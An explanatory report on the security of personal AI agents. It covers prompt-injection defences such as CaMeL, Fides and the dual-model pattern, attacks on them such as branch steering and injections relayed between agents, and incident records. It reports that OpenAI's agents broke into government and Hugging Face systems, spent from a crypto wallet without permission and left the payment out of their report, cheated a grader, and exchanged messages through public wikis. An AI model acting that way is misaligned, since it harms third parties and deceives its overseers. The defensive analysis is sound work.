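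A personal assistant loses more, because the limits that protect its user also block tasks the user wants done. Suppose the email assistant has its own mailbox, a $50 prepaid card and a short list of permitted recipients. It can read invoices the user forwards, pay small bills and send receipts to the accountant, but it can't answer a new client, search old mail for a quote or book a $300 flight. That may be enough for a user who wants help with routine bills, but one who wants to stop dealing with email would have the added work of forwarding it.

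Splitting the work among several agents can restore some of the abilities that the limits remove. IMDA recommends agents with narrow roles instead of one that can do everything. One agent could search the web for plumbers and hold no private data, while another reads the user's mail and can't send anything out. The user would copy the chosen plumber's name from one to the other. This takes a little of the user's time, and it works only while the agents stay separate. If they share a memory or can message each other, an instruction from a web page can reach the agent that reads the mail, and the mail can leave through the agent that browses.

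## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

A spending cap or a list of permitted destinations applies no matter what the agent is reading. A more selective rule would remove abilities only while a stranger's text is involved. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's own, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

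While the email assistant is working on a stranger's message, for example, it shouldn't be able to search the mailbox or charge the card, because the stranger can't. Applied literally, the rule also blocks useful work. The plumber can't charge the card, so a model that has read the plumber's invoice couldn't pay it. A practical design has to take the amount from the invoice without letting the invoice's text determine whether a payment happens.

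Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they look for narrower agents that can.

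### A planner that never reads the mail

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. One, here called the planner, takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The other, the reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. The planner refers to the reader's answers by name, as in "show summary 1 to the user", and never sees what they contain.

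Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, built on this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, adds an ordinary program, called an interpreter, that carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he asked for, at the address in his email. The planner receives this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, roughly like this:

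```
email    = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
name     = ask_reader("Which document does he want?", email)
address  = ask_reader("Which address does he give?", email)
document = find_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The interpreter runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it under the name `email`, where the planner cannot see it. It then passes the email to the reader, which must answer in a fixed form, such as a valid email address. The interpreter itself finds the file and prepares to send it.

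The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call and its labels and then allows or refuses it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar example, in which the policy always allows fetching an email but allows sending one only to a trusted address. If the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user.

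The division can also improve privacy. The reader's task is easier than the planner's, so a small model on the user's own computer may be able to do it. The company that supplies the planner would then never receive the mail.

### What an attacker can still do to Bob's document

Now suppose that an attacker has got instructions into Bob's email, perhaps inside a message that Bob forwarded.

Instructions to find the user's password-reset messages and send them to the attacker have no effect, because the program has no such step and the reader has no tools to carry them out. Even if the reader is completely fooled, it can only return a wrong document name or address.

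If the reader returns the attacker's address instead of Bob's, the program will still try to send the document there. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the original two-model design had no protection against this. In CaMeL, the policy stops the message because the address isn't on the user's trusted list, but it also stops the message if Bob really has a new address. The interpreter has no way to distinguish the two cases, so it asks the user in both.

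The program may accept a wrong document name. If the reader returns the name of a passport scan, the program attaches the scan and sends it to Bob. A policy that checks only the recipient allows this, and the attacker gets the scan if they control Bob's account. A stricter policy could also check whether Bob is allowed to read the file, but only if someone has recorded who may read it.

If the program also had the reader write a covering note, the attacker could choose the note's words too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a step, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

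### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the tools the agent uses, and their order, follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but cannot add a branch. CaMeL also enforces its policies on every tool call. This holds however often the model that reads the untrusted data obeys an attacker.

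The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The user's request must not contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's February exercise, an employee pasted an attacker's prompt into Claude Code. Had the employee pasted it into CaMeL, the planner would have received those instructions as the user's own. The tool descriptions must also be trustworthy, because the planner reads them and a malicious add-on could use them to mislead it. The interpreter must work correctly, the labels must be right, and the policies must forbid what the user would object to. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that designs that track data in this way are immune to rewording of an attack as long as their policies are correctly specified.

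### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers most often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, Slack, banking and travel. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark.

CaMeL did much worse at ordinary tasks in a later test. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let few attacks through. Ma and colleagues likewise found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences but lost the most ordinary tasks on four of the five models they tried.

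Some of the loss may come from the set-up. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before the tool runs, so it needs to know the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to get reasonable results, as CaMeL's developers had done.

With the formats supplied, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models with and without CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks divided among several agents. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better planners evidently lose less from not seeing the data, though a 13-point drop is still large.

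In a version of AgentDojo where several agents share the work, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 1.5% to zero for Fable 5. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so any benefit for that model would appear only against stronger attacks than the benchmark includes.

CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task.

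*SPA* (2026), a related design, gives an idea of how much the data-flow checks alone reduce an agent's usefulness. With a plan fixed in advance but without the checks, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 53% of AgentDojo's tasks. Turning the checks on stopped all the attacks but cut task completion to 29%, because the checks rejected many legitimate plans that passed untrusted data to a sensitive tool.

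An attack success rate of zero therefore needs an explanation, since an agent can score zero because its design rules out the attack, the model happened to resist the attacks in the test, or the agent does too little for an attacker to exploit. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a simple filter that chooses the agent's tools at the start and disables the rest also reached 0%, but the agent then completed 25% of tasks instead of 87%.

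### Six patterns and what each gives up

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. Some of the others are simple enough for a small developer to build.

| Pattern | How it works | Ability given up | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Reacting to results, or doing anything the developer didn't foresee | Nothing through fetched data |
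| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Changing the plan after reading | Change what goes into an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free-form answers, and comparison of one document with another | Get its own document misclassified |
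| Dual LLM | The planner handles the reader's answers without seeing them | Planning based on the content | Change the answers |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Steps that the program doesn't anticipate | Change values within the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model words its reply | Replies that take account of how the user put the request | Act through whatever text remains |

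Context minimisation deals mainly with attacks in the request itself, for example when a customer tries to talk a shop's chatbot into a discount.

An example of map-reduce is an agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the agent to send that file to accounts, which its author could also have achieved with a real invoice, but it can't cause the agent to send any other file.

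A fixed list of tools gives limited protection if an attacker can influence how the agent uses them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has committed to using only two harmless commands, which find and move files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

They expect fixed plans to make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because its actions should rarely depend on untrusted text. This is convincing for their examples, such as telling regular collaborators about a holiday, but much less so for a request to go through the new mail and deal with anything urgent, where the mail determines what needs doing.

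### Labels in Microsoft's products

Developers can now use data-flow tracking in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, although both versions of the feature are experimental. It is based on Fides, a system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft announced Fides as part of the toolkit in May 2026, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*.

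Fides lets the model choose each action as it goes, without requiring a complete plan in advance. The software keeps a running label for everything the model has read. One part of the label records whether all of it is trusted, and another records how confidential it is. Before a tool runs, the software checks the label against that tool's limit on what it accepts. This is close to the rule that an agent's privileges should drop when it reads a stranger's text.

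Microsoft's example resembles the attack through GitHub's connector. A bug report contains instructions for the agent to open a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. If the model follows them, Fides lets it open the file but then treats the model's text as private. Fides blocks the comment because the commenting tool accepts only public text. By default, Fides also hides untrusted text from the main model, which must send any questions about that text to a separate model that has no tools.

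A confidentiality label can also be a list of people. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to answer his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to ask about them. Priya's email is readable by Alex and Priya, and Marco's by Alex and Marco. A reply based on both may go only to people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

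The agent therefore can't send Marco the reply without asking. No attacker is involved here, so the label also guards against honest mistakes.

The same arithmetic can make the labels very restrictive. An email assistant that has read private messages from two different people in one run can't reply to either without permission, even about something trivial. Handling each message in a separate run would avoid this, but then the assistant couldn't use one message to answer another.

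In GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, the experimental version covers only some of the tools that connect the agent to GitHub. Microsoft's announcements do not include figures on how many tasks the protected agents complete.

Google has adopted less of the idea. In its Chrome browser, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks the agent's actions. Google says CaMeL and the two-model pattern partly inspired it. But the model that plans the actions still reads web pages, which Google acknowledges makes it vulnerable to injection. Chrome's design is closer to the automated checks in Claude Code than to CaMeL.

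### Plans for a whole computer screen

CaMeL suits tools with clear names and predictable outputs. An agent that operates a computer through its screen lacks such tools, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner anticipate the situations it might meet. Its plans included checks, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, with a branch for each answer. They averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the design, an agent using it completed 28% in a single attempt and 57% at least once in five attempts. A real user making several attempts would need some way to recognise a successful one.

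Foerster and colleagues also showed how an attacker can exploit the plan's branches, an attack they call branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to close cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site while following the user's plan exactly. Two extra defences each failed against some of the attacks. One checked the page's code, and the other asked a second model to confirm what was on the screen.

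### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step, wasting time and leaving work half done. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs. Their software maps every path the program could take and tests rules against that map. For the email assistant, one rule could be that no path leads to a payment unless the user has confirmed the amount. If a path breaks a rule, the software sends that path to the planner so it can write a new program. The map also includes some paths that could never occur, so the check may reject a safe program.

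### When one protected agent instructs another

Dividing work among agents with narrow roles limits what each one can access, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee no longer holds when work is divided this way. They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent queried the database, another sent messages, and a coordinator instructed both. The database contained an attacker's instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

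The coordinator's planner never saw that text, but its program pasted the summary into the instruction for the messaging agent. That agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its own planner read the attacker's words and added a step that emailed the data out.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains tool output, and the receiving agent's planner has no access to the data channel. No attack succeeded in 949 attempts against each of the five models. On AssetOpsBench, the extra separation reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

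### Wrong labels and wrong policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that users would have to write and update security policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in web security, wrote that he struggles to think such policies through himself. A company can have specialists write them, but an individual using an email assistant will probably accept whatever policies the developer chose.

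Default labels can also be wrong. If a developer forgets to label a tool, Microsoft's framework treats it as trusted and public, so one omission can let in an attacker's text without marking it as untrusted. GitHub's connector labels everything in a private code repository as trusted, although a colleague may have pasted in an outsider's text.

Labels can also get lost. Conventional tracking follows data as a program copies it, but a language model can pass on an attacker's influence by paraphrasing a text or by making a different decision because of it (Cai and Wen, 2026, *Ghost in the Agent*). Fides handles some of this by treating everything after the untrusted text as untrusted, but the label must also be kept when the agent saves a note and loads it in a later session. Cai and Wen's tool traces such influence better than a Fides-style system, but it can't block an action because it audits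 the agent's records afterwards.

When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the system usually asks the user whether to allow it, and people who get many such requests tend to approve them. Labels can make the request more informative by showing where the data came from and who would gain access to it. But if the user approves the attacker's address in the Bob example, the document goes to the attacker even though every part of CaMeL worked as designed.

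### False content that gives no orders

An attack can succeed even when the agent does nothing unusual. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the user asked an agent to book one hotel, while an attacker's review recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the review to the user. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack, although the policy rightly allowed the user to see public reviews.

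A false review in an answer usually does little harm, but the same weakness matters more when the user has asked for an action that depends on the content. If the user tells the email assistant to pay the plumber's latest bill, the plan must take the amount and account number from an email. An attacker could redirect the payment by forging an invoice with a different account number, without giving the model any instructions. CaMeL would label that number as untrusted, and a policy could require the user to confirm any new payee, but the design cannot verify that the invoice is genuine.

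### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

These designs lose the most function on tasks that can't be planned in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require this, covering shopping, software projects and daily life. For example, a checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, and the shop might then email it a code.

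CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four main models tested. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of them and Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 60%. These are old models, and a stronger planner would foresee more of the possible steps, such as handling a login page. But even a very capable planner can't respond to something it didn't foresee if it can't see the text.

Such tasks also carry the most risk. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much they let outside content determine what the agent does. The most open tasks, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list, leave the choice of action to that content. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, attacks on these tasks succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds.

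Some designs recover part of the loss by letting a model approve changes to the plan. In Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of these designs, DRIFT, completed 30–37% of tasks, and 1–3% of attacks succeeded. But an attacker can try to fool that model. When Ma and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defended agent, the success rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

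The user can also make the decision that the planner can't. Instead of asking the email assistant to deal with anything urgent, they could ask for a list of urgent messages and then request each action separately. Each request would come from a trusted source and could have a fixed plan. The assistant would still save the user much of the reading and typing, but it could no longer work through the mail unattended.

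## What harm has been recorded in real use

Reported incidents show the failures and losses that have occurred outside controlled tests of how often attacks work. Some incidents were demonstrations by researchers who broke into an agent to prove that they could, and others were attacks by criminals. The best-documented losses of 2026, however, came from agents that nobody had attacked.

### Demonstrations by researchers

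EchoLeak, a demonstration from June 2025, targeted Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker only had to send the user an email, which the user didn't have to open. According to Hive Security, Copilot processed the email during a routine summary of the mailbox and then sent files from the user's OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams to an outside server. Copilot had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

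In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security took control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant ran any of nine built-in tasks in response to a click, without checking that a person had made it (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Any other extension in the browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. If the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently. The order appeared to come from the user, as with the pasted prompt in Anthropic's February exercise.

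Constantin counts four such pieces of research in about ten days. Researchers found these flaws by looking for them, as they did the gaps in lists of permitted destinations. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible and shows which data it can reach. The number of demonstrations depends on how many researchers are searching, so it is a poor guide to how many users have lost anything.

### How often injections turn up

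Google's security staff searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and checked the final results by hand. Google says many were harmless pranks, such as an invisible instruction to AI assistants in one site's source code. Other site owners were trying to improve their search rankings or keep AI agents away. According to a daily.dev summary of Google's post, some injections were meant to steal data or destroy files, though few were sophisticated. Detections of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, they would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0).

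Check Point, a security company that examines text reaching AI models, reports that detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May and approached 1% of the prompts it observed in May (Check Point Research, 2026). It treats length as a clue because longer texts are more typical of attacks hidden in content or aimed at agents, so the 1% measures hidden injections only indirectly. Check Point also sells protection against such attacks, and the prompts it observes may not resemble those of a household assistant.

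By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect injection, as Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported.

Neither Google's count nor Check Point's can be used to estimate losses. Google counted pages whether or not an agent read them, and Check Point counted texts whether or not a model obeyed them. A web archive also contains no private email, the easiest way for an attacker to reach the email assistant. To confirm a theft through a hijacked agent, someone has to notice the loss and trace it through the agent's logs to an instruction in a particular message or page. Counts of attempts don't include that evidence, so they can't show how common confirmed thefts are.

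### Malicious add-ons and exposed agents

An installed add-on, such as an OpenClaw skill, has the agent's privileges, so a criminal who persuades a user to install a malicious one doesn't need to hide instructions in an email.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) classified 521 security weaknesses in reports from OpenClaw's users and developers. Unsafe execution, which includes malicious skills and other untrusted code, accounted for 61 (11.7%). One Reddit user described software that "real devs installed" and that secretly collected their cloud credentials and SSH keys, which are files used to log in to remote computers. After removing such an add-on, the victim also has to replace every credential the agent could read, because the thief can still use the copies from anywhere.

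Some owners expose their agents to strangers by setting them up wrongly. Another post mentioned more than 900 OpenClaw gateways, the programs through which an agent receives its commands, that were leaking keys and chats for this reason. An intruder who finds an open gateway may not need a prompt injection or an add-on to get in.

Akhond and colleagues treat these posts as reports, not confirmed breaches. The posts are good evidence of how add-ons and open gateways can expose users, but they don't show how many users lost data.

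### Deleted data and unwanted spending

Agents have been destroying data by mistake for at least two years. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 case in which Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave an agent SSH access to a computer. The agent made system changes he hadn't intended and left the computer unusable.

In the best-known OpenClaw case, Summer Yue of Meta lost her entire inbox, according to an early 2026 *Times of India* headline that Akhond and colleagues cite. Hers is one of many cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of damaged files, and Anthropic found harm in flagged Claude Code sessions. A backup that the agent can't reach would limit most of these losses.

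One Reddit user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Restoring a backup can't undo messages like these. Another user's agent got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. A spending cap with the model provider would have limited the bill.

OpenAI has reported a stranger case of unauthorised spending. On 26 June 2026, one of its models was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed a small amount of currency to try it out on a test network. The model had no funded account and no permission to spend. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model checked 362 accounts whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public. It then paid the fees from one that had enough money.

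The currency had little real value, so the direct loss was tiny. But in its logged reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable. It left the payment out of its final report to the testers, so a user who relied on that report would not have known about it. OpenAI found the payment on 25 September, 91 days later, during an audit of old runs.

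### Intrusions by OpenAI's agents

The most serious incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI's own agents, mostly running unreleased models during training or internal tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in cybersecurity tests that July broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

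OpenAI then reviewed its models' earlier activity and disclosed six more incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They included hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). By mid-October, OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

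Many of these intrusions began with routine research tasks. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) describes an agent that was researching public spending on medicines. On 18 June, it entered a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Hensley's *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (2026) reports that the agent accessed aggregate spending data and some non-public files. It did not reach individual medical records.

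OpenAI learned of the intrusion in mid-August but waited until 10 September to notify Medicare. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the only notice had been an email to a generic government inbox. He made the case public on 23 September. OpenAI apologised six days later and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the intrusions also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

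Another agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. Forlini reports that the automated program grading the agent's work marked some of the resulting answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has explained that if a grader misses the cheating and rewards the answer, training makes similar cheating more likely.

Other attempts failed or did little damage. Hensley lists apparently unsuccessful attempts in May against a University of New Mexico digital library and Data USA, a public source of employment and education data. The nonprofit Transluce found that agents had tested data providers for flaws during routine tasks, according to *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that agents had found access keys left exposed online and used them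 to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The site publishes its figures, so the agents exposed no secrets, but the keys belonged to other people.

Even deciding what counts as an intrusion can be hard. Hensley lists the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare among the targets of attempted breaches. OpenAI said the activity there "seemed consistent with public access" and was too minor to meet its standard for disclosure.

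Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had such cases. According to Smalley and Greig, it revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, which it did not name.

These incidents are imperfect evidence about personal agents. Test models may run with weaker safeguards than a finished product such as Dots, and OpenAI says it has since cut off live internet access in these test environments and extended its monitoring. A personal agent, however, needs the live internet to do its job. The incidents also show that limits on the user's data can't prevent every harm, because an agent that holds no private data can still break into someone else's website when that is the quickest way to finish a task.

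One of the leaks affected ordinary users. OpenAI found 53 instances in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted addresses. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, calls this the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data. Most but not all of the images had been removed by late September. The affected users hadn't given those agents any task. Their images were in OpenAI's training systems because they hadn't opted out of having their data used for training, so restrictions on a personal agent would not have protected them.

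### What OpenClaw users report

Akhond and colleagues give the broadest view of everyday problems with one agent, OpenClaw. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and used two language models to pick out those that might concern security. Both models selected 1,218 posts, and human reviewers kept 162 of them. They also examined 358 GitHub issues that OpenClaw's developers had labelled as security-related, and kept 180.

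The largest group of weaknesses, 35.3%, concerned access, such as open gateways or agents acting beyond their permissions. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18.4%, and injection made up 16.7%. The injection category includes ordinary failures to check input as well as prompt injection.

These percentages show how often people wrote about a topic, and some posts describe a fear rather than an incident. The post that gave the study its title, for example, says that a malicious email "could" steal data but reports no theft. The 162 posts out of 25,000 also don't mean that 0.6% of users had a security problem, because most people who use a program never post about it.

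The study may also have missed many relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that belonged in the study. By the calculation used earlier for the Trajectory Labs test, up to 1.5% of the posts both models rejected could still be relevant. If both models rejected nearly all of the roughly 24,000 remaining posts, that could be as many as 360 relevant posts, over twice the number in the study. Akhond and colleagues accordingly call their counts lower bounds.

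They also extracted 543 pieces of security advice from the comments and sorted them into seven kinds:

| Kind of advice | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access | 27% | Give the agent a token that only lets it propose changes |
| Isolate the agent | 17% | Run it in a container with read-only permissions |
| Monitor and audit | 14% | Record what the agent did for later review |
| Distrust add-ons | 12% | Write your own skills and avoid the public store |
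| Protect credentials | 10% | Keep real credentials out of experiments |
| Require approval | 10% | Have the agent ask before making any change |
| Restrict the network | 10% | Keep the agent's interface off the public internet |

The shares measure how popular each piece of advice is, which doesn't establish that it works. But users recommended limits on access almost three times as often as approval prompts, which fits the evidence that people approve most requests. Akhond and colleagues think users repeat such advice to make up for safeguards missing from the product, and they want developers to build these controls in by default.

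### What the record cannot show

Nobody publishes a reliable count of agent sessions, so the number of known incidents doesn't give the risk per session. Suppose 100 thefts came to light in a year. That would be one known theft per 10 million sessions if people had run a billion sessions, but one per 100,000 if they had run 10 million. If only one theft in 50 came to light, the true rate would be 50 times higher in either case.

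Many thefts probably go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place. OpenAI had records of its own agents' activity and still needed three months to find the cryptocurrency payment. An OpenClaw user who kept the default settings may have no logs left to search. A user who notices a fraudulent card payment may be unable to tell whether the card number leaked through the agent or through a shop, and the bank will record the case as card fraud either way.

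Victims have no general duty to report incidents, and developers decide much of what they disclose. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover episodes like those at OpenAI. OpenAI, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, says that AI developers lack a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends what incident reports should contain and what information developers should keep for investigators.

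Voluntary disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies, because a developer that published nothing would show no incidents on a list drawn from such disclosures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents in its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and believes most of them happened in real use. Anthropic's reports on its own models account for 21 of the 24, and an OpenAI blog post accounts for the other three.

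The record also predates Muse and Dots, which launched in September. Google's scan ended in February, Check Point's figures stop in May and the Reddit posts stop in July. Criminals now have a better reason to spend weeks on one attack, because an email that works against Muse could work on millions of similar agents whose owners have connected their mail and payment cards. But better-trained models make each attempt less likely to succeed. Past incidents can't show which effect will be stronger.

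### Willison's prediction for 2026

Willison predicted that 2026 would bring a major security disaster involving coding agents. The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest candidate. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", but the agents were part of a developer's internal tests, not writing code on a customer's computer, and no criminal had hijacked them.

Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis. In September, Willison (2026) described this in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* as the latest "accidental cyberattack".

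His prediction has arguably come true if accidental intrusions by a developer's own models count, but none of the incidents described here fulfils it if it requires large losses among people who use coding agents. A large theft could still be undiscovered, since OpenAI took months to notice much of what its agents did in May and June.

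## How to weigh the worst case that remains

A user has to decide without knowing the probability of a serious loss, because past incidents don't show it. In David C's test, the developer assumes that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent holds, and asks whether the outcome would be tolerable. David C adds that whoever owns the risk should know that prompt injection will remain a risk after all the defences are in place. The owner may be a manager in a company, but for a personal agent it is the user.

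### The email assistant's worst case

To apply the test, the user lists every tool and stored credential, imagines a hostile stranger using each one for a day or two, and then checks which other accounts the stranger could reach from there. For the email assistant in its simplest form, with no approval prompts and no spending limit, the list looks like this:

| What the assistant can do | What an attacker could do with it | Can the user undo it? |
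|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Copy years of letters, including medical ones and other people's confidences | No |
| Open password-reset messages | Take over shopping, storage and social media accounts, and perhaps a bank account | Partly: the user may recover the accounts, but not the data copied from them |
| Send messages | Ask friends for money, or give clients false bank details, from the user's real address | No, though a quick warning may save some of them |
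| Delete messages | Destroy contracts, receipts and photographs | Yes, with a separate backup |
| Pay by card | Spend up to the card's limit | Sometimes, by disputing the payment |
| Keep notes | Change how the assistant handles later tasks | Yes, if the user finds the note |

Password resets add the most to this list. A login code sent by text message protects an account only if the agent can't read the texts. In *A sane but extremely bull case on OpenClaw (Clawdbot)*, Brandon Wang describes an agent that can read his texts, including login codes, and log in to his bank. He acknowledges that it could in theory empty his account.

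An attacker who controls the assistant may also be able to hide the theft. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly points out that whoever controls an agent can filter the messages its user sees (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2026), so the morning summary might leave out the bank's fraud alert. Switching the assistant off may not end the attack. Dash (2026), in *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream*, notes that an attacker with stolen access tokens can impersonate the user without tricking the model again.

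Some users can decide from the list alone. A lawyer whose mailbox holds clients' secrets may decide that no amount of time saved justifies the risk in the first row. Others will find their list unpleasant but not clearly intolerable, and they need a way to weigh it against what the assistant does for them.

### Expected loss and the break-even probability

The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If *p* is the chance of a successful attack in a year, *L* the loss it causes and *B* the yearly benefit of using the agent, then use pays on average when

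*B* > *p* × *L*, or *p* < *B* / *L*

The ratio *B* / *L* is the break-even probability.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the email assistant saves its user time worth $1,000 a year and that a successful attack would cost $40,000. The break-even probability of an attack is 1,000 / 40,000 = 2.5% a year. If the user puts the risk at 1%, the expected loss is $400 a year, which leaves an average gain of $600. At 5%, the expected loss is $2,000, which is more than the assistant saves, so it isn't worth using.

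Now suppose the user confines the assistant by giving it a separate mailbox, a prepaid card and a short list of permitted recipients. The benefit falls to $700, because the user has to forward messages by hand, but the assistant can cost the user at most $500 a year. Even if an attacker took the full $500 every year, the user would still be $200 ahead, so using the assistant is worthwhile however likely an attack is.

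The unconfined assistant might still be the better choice if attacks were rare enough. With the same *p* for both versions, it wins when

1,000 − 40,000*p* > 700 − 500*p*, or *p* < 300 / 39,500 ≈ 0.76%

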